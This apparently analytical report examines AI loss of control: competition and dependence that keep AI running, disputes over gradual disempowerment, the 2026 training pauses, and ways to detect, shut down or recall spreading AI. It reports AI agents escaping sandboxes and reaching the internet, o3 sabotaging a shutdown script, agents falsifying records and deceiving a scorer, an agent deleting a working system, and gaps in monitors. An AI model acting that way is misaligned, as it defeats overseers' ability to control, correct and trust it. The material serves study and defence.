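Judging results works when a bad result appears soon and people can undo it. A customer who gets the wrong refund will usually complain, and the company can correct it. But a security hole in software may stay hidden for months. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw introduced during AI research can end up in a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and can be removed only by training the model again.

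Limiting an agent's permissions helps least when its job requires broad ones. An agent that does AI research has to run code and use a lot of processors, so it could do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. If agents have to ask for extra permissions, people must review the requests. A thousand agents that each ask twice a day would produce 2,000 requests a day, which would occupy four people if each request took a minute. Those people would be as prone to automation bias as any other reviewers. Stix and colleagues also worry that more advanced systems could manipulate users into granting more permissions than they should.

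Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people still understand this kind of work. In their "comprehension audits", the staff responsible for a piece of research would explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If none of them could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that research. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

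Such audits would sample projects and leave most unexamined, but they could reveal that a company was losing its understanding in general. The pause would be harder to achieve. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that commits an AI company to stop when its staff no longer understand what they are building, and a company that made this commitment alone might fall behind its competitors.

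## When competition and dependence keep AI running

Firms that use AI, like the companies that develop it, may fall behind if they hold back while their competitors don't. Each firm adopts AI partly because its competitors have, and after a few years it may have no employees who can do the work without AI. The firm then keeps the AI running because stopping it would be hard, even though the AI never escaped or resisted anyone and nobody decided to make it hard to stop.

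### Ten firms that would all rather go back

In an invented example of how this can happen, ten firms each earn $100 million a year. A firm that hands its trading decisions to AI agents saves $10 million a year, but the agents make the market less stable, which costs every firm, including that one, $3 million a year. Each firm is therefore $7 million better off if it adopts the agents, whatever the others do. Once all ten have adopted them, each saves $10 million but loses $30 million, so it earns $80 million. If only one firm then stopped using the agents, it would earn $73 million.

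All ten firms would gain if they went back together, so a rule binding them all would solve the problem. Dependence makes going back harder. If each firm had dismissed the people who used to make the decisions, and replacing them cost $50 million, going back would take two and a half years to pay for itself. If the whole industry had lost the skills, and rebuilding them cost each firm $400 million, it would take twenty years, and most boards would probably carry on as they were.

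Competition alone doesn't produce the bad result. If each adopter cost every firm only $500,000, each of the ten would end up with $105 million and none would want to go back to working without AI. Anyone making the pessimistic argument about AI therefore has to show that adoption does harm that the adopter doesn't bear, or harm that people notice only after the alternatives have gone.

### Autonomous technology

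The worry is older than AI agents. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for every method people adopt because it is the most efficient, in offices and schools as well as factories. He argued that technique is autonomous in the sense that once efficiency is the only test, people no longer really choose. They adopt the most efficient method or lose to those who do.

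The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and paid more attention to how people come to go along with technology. A large technology works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it, as they did when they built roads and petrol stations for cars. People also tend to adjust their aims to the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. A hospital that used AI to sort its patients might start recording only the symptoms the software could process. To stop using the software, it would then have to rebuild its old records and habits.

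### Companies that no longer need people

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied a similar idea to whole companies in his Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines an electric car battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an AI, because each change makes it more profitable. Later an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries go only into trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

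Alexander saw a gap in his own argument. People fund the first companies and buy their products, so every chain of suppliers should end with a human customer or shareholder. A steel company and a mining-robot company could trade with each other forever, but nobody would have a reason to set up such a loop, so it would only arise by accident. He thought it more plausible that companies would drift from what human customers want. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a human customer and a mine, and each passed on 99% of what the previous layer wanted, only 37% would be left at the end. He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive before such an economy could form.

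His example of a company that nobody could close is more practical. A programmer writes a ride-hailing app that takes payment in bitcoin and gives a share to anyone who lends it processing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but the app would run for as long as drivers and passengers used it, without needing stolen machines or the ability to hide.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) explains why stopping one company might achieve little. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same outcome no matter who carries out which step. Critch gives the harmless example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up.

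In his more dangerous example, the "production web", companies start using AI to manage their staff, and those without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction and energy, until together they can operate without outside suppliers. People get plenty of cheap goods, so courts see no harm to consumers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

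Critch tells the story three times with different details. Management is automated first in one version and engineering in another. In the third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments don't carry it out, because they would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

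The weakest step in the argument is the one from automation to harm. A fully automated company whose AI managers served its shareholders could trade as fast as any other, so competition doesn't explain why the companies' goals would diverge from people's. Critch assumes that the AI managers' real objectives are opaque products of training. The loss of farmland and water doesn't require this assumption, because a company can serve its shareholders well and still use up a resource that everyone shares. Critch proposes addressing both problems by giving AI systems a strong aversion to pushing people aside and by reducing the competitive pressure.

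### Gradual disempowerment, from the economy to the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. They consider the second reason more important, and easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen these systems work without people.

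The argument begins with the economy. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. People can buy what they want mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, companies that insist on human decisions lose business, and young people have less reason to train for jobs that may disappear. Most income then goes to the owners of AI systems, or to the systems themselves if they hold money, and production shifts towards what they buy.

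People might still be richer than today. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share of output fell from 60% to 10%, total pay would rise by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this combination of higher pay and a smaller share relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because automated industries outbid them.

Cultural ideas and customs spread from person to person, and one that ruined its followers used to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens once AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, which became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour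 in other companies' models. Sydney spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it, though it did little damage.

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run offices and courts. Officials can refuse bad orders, and the public can stop cooperating. If AI companies paid most of the tax and AI systems did most of the policing and administration, a government could ignore its citizens more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians who voted on them.

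Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing the economy, the state or culture can weaken another of the three, so people may not be able to rely on the state to correct the economy or on culture to correct the state. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on that money, and the government would no longer depend on their work. Companies that profit from automation can also spend part of the profit on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

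Kulveit and colleagues probably put too much weight on labour. Pensioners in many countries do no paid work and pay less tax than they did when employed, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that established institutions can outlast the state's need for its citizens' work and taxes, even if that need helped to create them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens to serve as police, judges and soldiers.

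### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues describe how the same pressures could lead society into a "state of vulnerability" as companies and governments give AI systems more important work, wider access and more authority. Society could reach this state without anything going wrong first. Advanced AI systems would then have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control if they were misaligned or simply malfunctioned.

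Stix and colleagues think society would very likely face a threat of loss of control at some point, because nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance. The argument is strong if the risk stays constant, since a 1% chance of a trigger each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. But if engineers halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total would never reach 2%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than dependence grows.

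They would still allow AI in some important work, but they want governments to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, limits on what AI systems may do, and emergency plans that officials can carry out quickly. Competition makes this difficult because each measure costs money every year, and that money seems wasted in any year without an accident.

### AI as a normal technology

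Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this doesn't require drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt.

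*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of an AI method from its effect on the economy. Researchers develop a model, companies turn it into products, some people try these out, and organisations eventually change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the stages with language models. The model comes first, then an AI code editor, then people who use the editor to make simple apps, and finally software that adapts itself to each user. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and routines around them.

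If AI spreads in the same way, companies will discover many of its faults while they still have staff who can work without it. Regulators will have time to write rules, and insurers and courts will have time to decide who pays for mistakes. A firm that hands decisions to AI too early may lose money to a more careful rival, so competition could discourage recklessness.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both parts of this argument, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling AI systems whose goals they have not managed to align with their own. The comparison with electricity has an obvious weakness, because a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, while an office worker can start using a new AI model the day it comes out.

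People can become dependent on a technology even if they adopt it slowly, as they did with electricity, so the optimistic case rests more on institutions than on the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that people depend completely on electricity and still control it through engineers, safety codes and regulators. But AI agents increasingly make decisions for their users, which an electricity grid doesn't do, so people would have to control what AI decides as well as whether it is on.

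In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to the question of what governments should do. They concede that slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, who don't have to reorganise a company before they use a new model. They still oppose heavy restrictions on what AI companies may release, arguing that preventing the spread of dangerous models depends on a single barrier and that determined rivals can match the leading models within months. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society.

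Resilience would help against dependence too. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its AI systems has more freedom to switch them off. But usually one organisation pays for resilience and everyone else benefits, as when one firm goes back alone in the example of the ten firms. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that governments have been slow to invest in it.

### Whether people would resist

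Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also criticises Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment argument for describing only feedback that makes matters worse (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). In their account, people lose influence step by step and do little about it. But disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised opposition, which can change how quickly a technology spreads and who controls it.

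His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also points to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on the use of AI during their 2023 strike. He expects the European Union, with its stronger worker protections, and China, with its tighter state control, to follow different paths from the United States. This would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

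Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland: an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. People have also sometimes given up technologies after adopting them. Germany decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power, on which millions of people relied, but it needed other sources of power and didn't close its last reactors until 2023.

These examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička himself says. The writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, whereas a strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on employers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence, opposition has to succeed before AI has replaced most of the people who might strike. Jedlička thinks this is possible because many of the workers now under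 threat are skilled professionals well placed to organise.

Jedlička also describes how people whose jobs and income come from AI could become a political bloc that defends it, making it harder to stop, while those who have lost work form a movement against it. This is close to Critch's third story, in which a government can't shut down the automated companies without fighting the citizens who live off them. Jedlička therefore disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues partly about whether the process would be quiet, but even if there were conflict, people might not regain control.

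### Adoption, dependence and lost skills in 2026

More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of slow diffusion. It fits the fuller version better, because trying a chatbot comes earlier in diffusion than reorganising a company around AI. The American economy had not changed dramatically by May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. National averages could still hide losses among groups such as young people looking for their first job in an exposed profession.

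Use of AI agents is uneven even among people who build AI. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the most enthusiastic researchers spend more than ten times as much on agents as a typical researcher, with some bills above $7,000 a day. Most people use agents sparingly and hesitantly. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, but it may not last long in an industry that promotes heavy users.

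A company's dependence on AI is how hard it would be for the company to stop using it, which user counts and spending don't measure. A company that uses AI for everything but could return to its old methods within a week is less dependent than one that uses it for a single task nobody remembers how to do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Those figures would show how much people have delegated, but not whether they could take the work back. To test that, a company could switch its AI off for a day every few months and measure how much work still got done.

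The existing evidence is thinner. Several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours, where researchers could get help with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work, according to Fortune. This is a small example of people giving up an alternative to AI for a sensible reason. The teams could restart office hours tomorrow, but that would become harder if the people who answered the questions left or forgot how. In Shen and Tamkin's experiments, developers who used AI learned less about the code they were writing, which suggests that people who use AI can fail to develop skills at all. The experiments were too short to show an industry losing its skills.

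### Whether the 2026 pauses lasted

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, which counts against the strongest claims about autonomous technology. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic also halted some training, and OpenAI later shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions set the companies back while several were competing for the lead.

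OpenAI's halts in training were short. The company was training its most capable models again by September, when one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It stopped a second time and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during this second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

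The second pause ended because OpenAI judged that it had fixed the problem. A short pause that leads to repairs can be better than a long one that doesn't, but OpenAI was judging its own repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

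Eleven days is 3% of a year, so the pause is weak evidence that a company would stop for long enough to lose its position. Executives also seem to doubt that one would. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development, days after Anthropic had called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Employees of AI companies have also called for a coordinated slowdown. The ten firms in the example should want such coordination, since none gains by going back alone. A rule that slowed everyone equally would also protect the companies already in front.

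Such an agreement would depend on what each company believed about the others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical model of two rival firms. At intermediate levels of trust, the model has two stable outcomes: both firms stop immediately, or both race on to disaster. At high levels of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever, and each doubling of the odds that a firm is rational cuts that chance to about a quarter. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, concludes that companies would have to share information about their progress and let others verify it, as countries have done in nuclear arms control.

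OpenAI's second pause shows how far the industry is from this. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A competitor that had paused in solidarity could have stayed paused for three weeks before finding out.

The pauses also didn't test whether a company can withdraw a service that people already rely on. They covered the training and internal use of new models, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a product from customers who had never had it. When OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o in 2025, it gave in to its users even though they had a newer model to use instead.

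## Shutting down or recalling AI that has spread

OpenAI could pause its own models in 2026 because they ran on processors it controlled. As an AI system spreads, more people have to act to stop it, and each of them can see less of it.

| What has spread | Who can act | What they switch off | Cost to bystanders | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that only its developer runs | The developer | The servers that run it | Customers lose the service | Stored weights, and whatever its agents left on other machines |
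| An agent that depends on outside providers | The model provider, cloud host or payment company | Its accounts and credentials | Providers may cut off honest customers by mistake | The agent's files, which can start again elsewhere |
| An open-weight model on many private machines | Each holder | That holder's copy | People lose a tool they use for ordinary work | Copies whose holders want to keep them |
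| Copies that spread by themselves | Owners of the machines, and the firms that supply their software and connections | One copy at a time, and the routes between machines | Work stops on disconnected machines, including some without a copy | Copies on machines that nobody checks |

### A model that only its developer runs

Even a developer cannot shut down a large model by turning off one machine, because the model runs on many servers at once. In July OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model when it shut down the rest.

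OpenAI has since changed its emergency procedure, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Knight Capital had no such rule, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

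In half an hour, the 1,000 agents in the earlier example could take about 4,200 more actions. But half an hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took up to 13 hours to get from one server worker to administrator-level access. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before that breach. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next attack in time, because OpenAI now knows what this one looked like.

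The procedure fails if the monitor detects nothing. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none.

A switch is also unreliable if the agent can change it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes an experiment in which Palisade Research set up a script to shut down a model's environment in the middle of a task. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script 79 times out of 100. Telling models clearly that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer, but some models still sabotaged the script. The model could edit this script, but a developer can normally cut off a server from a machine that the agent can't reach, and the experiment is a good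 reason to keep shutdown controls on such machines.

### An agent that depends on outside providers

An agent that rents its model, server and payment account can lose access to any of them. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials. The operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The narrower options let a firm stop one faulty agent without stopping the others. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a seller's description of its own product.

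If an agent has no owner to shut it down, a provider has to identify it among its customers. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of which are ownerless agents, and a test that recognises 90% of the agents but wrongly flags one honest customer in 1,000. The test would flag 90 agents and about 1,000 honest customers. Suspending them all at once would cut off about 11 honest customers for every agent. The provider could first ask the flagged customers to prove their identity, which would do less harm but give the agents more time.

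The agent's files would survive the closure of its account, and they are small enough that the agent could restart with any provider that accepts it as a customer. Providers would therefore have to tell each other about the accounts they close, or each would have to discover the agent for itself.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Recalling an AI model is harder than recalling a car, because the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded the weights, and a person who deletes the file may have another copy. If 10,000 people had a model and 99.9% of them deleted it on request, ten would still have it, and any of them could publish it again.

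The developer can take the file off its own website and ask Hugging Face to do the same, which prevents new downloads there. It can also change the licence, but some people will ignore the new terms. Neither step removes the altered versions that other people have published. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) cites a count of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories containing models with deliberately weakened safeguards, which users had downloaded 43.1 million times. The altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

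Britain's AISI therefore calls the open release of models with dangerous capabilities a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. Even if recall were possible, it would take useful tools away from people who had done nothing wrong. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A critic in the same article argues that attackers gain more from open models because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

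In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. This would give governments some power over private copies, since an unauthorised copy's weights could still exist but have no chips to run on. Every country with access to the most advanced chips would have to cooperate, and chips already in use would presumably keep working without authorisation.

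As long as recall is impossible, defenders have to prepare before a dangerous ability reaches an open model. How much time they have depends on how far open models trail closed ones:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |

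The general figure is an average since January 2026, and Epoch AI compares the gap to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's figure. Cyber ability matters more than general ability here because a self-spreading model has to break into machines.

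The general lag may be longer than Epoch AI's figure. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's figure, the real lag is nearer seven or eight months.

By any of these estimates, an ability that appears in a closed model in January will probably be in a downloadable one before the end of the year. That leaves little time for organisations that are slow to install security updates, like those WannaCry hit two months after Microsoft released the fix. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open models, so any warning would have to come from tests of earlier closed models.

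### Finding copies that nobody owns

Before people can remove an ownerless agent, somebody has to notice it. Bollinger and colleagues asked how outsiders could do this using open-source intelligence, which is the systematic analysis of information that anyone can obtain without secret access. They interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. Five of them show the range:

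| Trace | How feasible to detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users post of AI systems deceiving or disobeying them | High | An ownerless agent has no user to post them |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than its purpose needs | High | The rating rests on the judgement of a few experts |
| Traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | Ordinary software developers produce it too |
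| Unexpected connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high for regulators with access to private records | Most of the records are private |
| Activity at a pace or at hours that no person keeps | Medium | An agent can easily imitate human hours |

Bollinger and colleagues think the most promising way to find AI agents that have spread is to monitor their traffic to model providers. One interviewee said that the most capable models need at least 8 to 16 GPUs, so only a few companies can run them, and an agent that uses such a model has to contact one of those companies repeatedly. Most outsiders can't see who contacts a model provider, so this monitoring is mainly a task for the providers and network operators, who can.

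An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machine doesn't produce this traffic. Bollinger and colleagues concede that such an agent leaves almost no trace for outsiders to find, and they warn that the chance to detect agents may be lost as more of them run locally. Several of their interviewees doubted that this would matter soon, because models on consumer hardware reasoned poorly. The 2026 experiments with small models make their doubt harder to accept.

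Bollinger and colleagues published in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and had no confirmed case to test their ratings against. One security engineer told them about spending years trying to detect abnormal server behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". Searching for known signs of earlier attacks had worked better. If the same is true for rogue AI, the records of this year's incidents may help defenders more than a general theory of how it behaves.

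The Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted publicly and found 698 credible incidents of scheming, or covert pursuit of a goal, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, though some of the rise may reflect more people using agents and posting what went wrong. The users who posted were watching the AI system when it misbehaved. An ownerless agent would have no such user, so the first reports would have to come from its victims or customers.

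Volunteers have already used open-source detection to find agents. The Nightingale collective reported agents on a German wiki before OpenAI acknowledged them, and the Swarmchasers discovered Tencent's fleet while it was still running. Both groups followed what agents did or wrote on public websites. These cases are better evidence about open-source detection than an expert's rating, but the agents had not been trying to hide from readers. Agents that left nothing in public would be much harder for volunteers to find.

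Volunteers also can't close an account or disconnect a server. They have to persuade a company to do it, and if they publish their findings to put pressure on the company, the agents may read them, as Tencent's agents did. Bollinger and colleagues propose a permanent international monitoring network, funded from outside the AI industry, that would work with government AI safety institutes to get access to private records.

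Governments would also want to know whether a person was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants found that a central need was to work out who was responsible. A government that mistook agents no one controlled for a rival's weapon might retaliate against an uninvolved country.

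### Deciding how serious the signs are

The IST report proposes a warning scale, similar to those for terrorism, based on seven indicators. These are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, skilful pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. In shortened form, the levels are:

- Level 0: nobody has observed any of the indicators.
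- Level 1: they appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same indicator.
- Level 3: several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern, or two indicators occur together.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread and harmful, with three or more indicators in one case and signs of concealment, or systems actively undermine safety mechanisms.
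- Level 5: control has broken down, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say what the current level is, and their scale leaves much to interpretation when applied to real cases. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage. On its own, that incident is level 2. The Hugging Face agents took resources without permission, tried to deceive a scoring program, falsified records and undermined OpenAI's safeguards, which points to level 4. But they did so during a test, and one case doesn't show that such incidents are widespread.

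A government could hardly tie emergency powers to a scale on which the same event could be rated 2 or 4. But the report makes a good case for acting at the lower levels, because systems may already be in use everywhere by the time they reach level 4.

### Removing copies that spread by themselves

Palisade and Anthropic have both warned that self-spreading copies would have no central point that anyone could shut off, and no company could delete them all with one command. Defenders may still be able to limit the spread. They never had such a command for computer worms either, and instead had to bring the reproduction number R below 1.

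Ordinary security measures can still slow the spread. Patching known holes makes each attempt to spread less likely to succeed. Disconnecting an infected machine ends its attempts, and revoking stolen passwords and keys blocks access that patches would not. Suppose R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 3, and each of the three measures cuts it by a third. Any one measure would lower R to 2, any two to 1.33, and all three to 0.89, which is below 1, so the outbreak would shrink. The gain would be smaller if copies blocked from one route used another.

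The copies may also be more centralised than the warning suggests. Many copies of the Toronto worm depended on a few machines with GPUs, which defenders could look for first.

AI makes patching more urgent because attackers can now use it to develop attacks from published fixes. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Installing a patch still protects a machine against that particular attack. The danger is greatest in the days between a fix's publication and its installation, a gap that software makers could shorten.

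Disconnecting a machine works even if nobody understands how the copy got in, but the owner loses whatever else the machine was doing. A hospital that has divided its network into sections can cut off one section and keep treating patients using the rest. It then has to clean and patch the disconnected machines before reconnecting them, or the same program may infect them again. Anyone revoking credentials also has to revoke the ones that agents left behind, because other agents can reuse them, as happened at OpenAI.

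The cheap home devices in Anthropic's study could be the hardest to clear. Their owners would probably notice nothing wrong, and some makers may never issue an update. The Conficker worm survived for years on neglected machines after defenders had cut it off from its author. Repeating the same clean-up would also tend to leave behind the copies that are hardest to detect.

### Options that would shut down much more than the AI

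*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers what the United States could do alone and quickly if all this failed. It assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would often be better when people know the target.

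The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires. At full strength, the pulse would create 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components. But a windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, and only about 100,000 square kilometres under each explosion would receive more than three quarters of the pulse's full strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that level would take about 150 explosions.

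Nobody can know how much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would destroy until someone sets one off. The pulses could wreck power grids, which people need at least as much as the AI does, and other nuclear powers might mistake the pulses for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that using them may not be a workable option.

Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but it would disrupt payments, emergency services and much else. Vermeer examined three ways to do it:

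- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that traffic should take. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment, and most are probably abroad.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers could switch them off. Nine of them are American, so this is more feasible. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI might not need names to find other machines.
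- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these and over 600 undersea cables, existing or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic without ending it.

All three would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm outbreak in 1988 had the same problem on a smaller scale.

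The last option is to release other software against the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the processing power that the AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the AI. This software would have an advantage because its makers could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only stolen machines. But software powerful enough to win might be too independent for people to control. The Code Red II worm held back the original Code Red for a time, but server owners then had to remove both worms.

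Vermeer considers such tools highly speculative but more likely to work than the other options. He concludes that existing technical tools may be ineffective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and planning more important. If governments agreed on their roles beforehand, they could act together on particular networks and data centres instead of gambling on one drastic step. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection of model weights, which would keep the most capable models in the easiest row of the first table.

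The self-copying systems of 2026 are far weaker than the AI that Vermeer imagines, so none of this shows that they would be unstoppable. None of them would justify these measures, which would do far more damage than a worm.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, they must respond, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. If a model's weights have been published, a recall could only stop further distribution.

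Signatories must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. For comparison, OpenAI took at least 29 days after identifying the Medicare break-in to tell Australia about it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.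 It is therefore doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down any copies of their models that they controlled, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The state's later SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut their models down.

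## Which comparisons hold

Writers often compare spreading AI to a disease, a weed or a fire, and the comparison they choose affects what they recommend. Someone thinking of an epidemic will want to isolate infected machines, while someone thinking of a weed may expect to spend years removing copies.

The table compares AI with the usual analogies, including grey goo, an imagined swarm of tiny machines that turns living things into copies of itself.

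| | What is copied | What it feeds on | What limits it | How it can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
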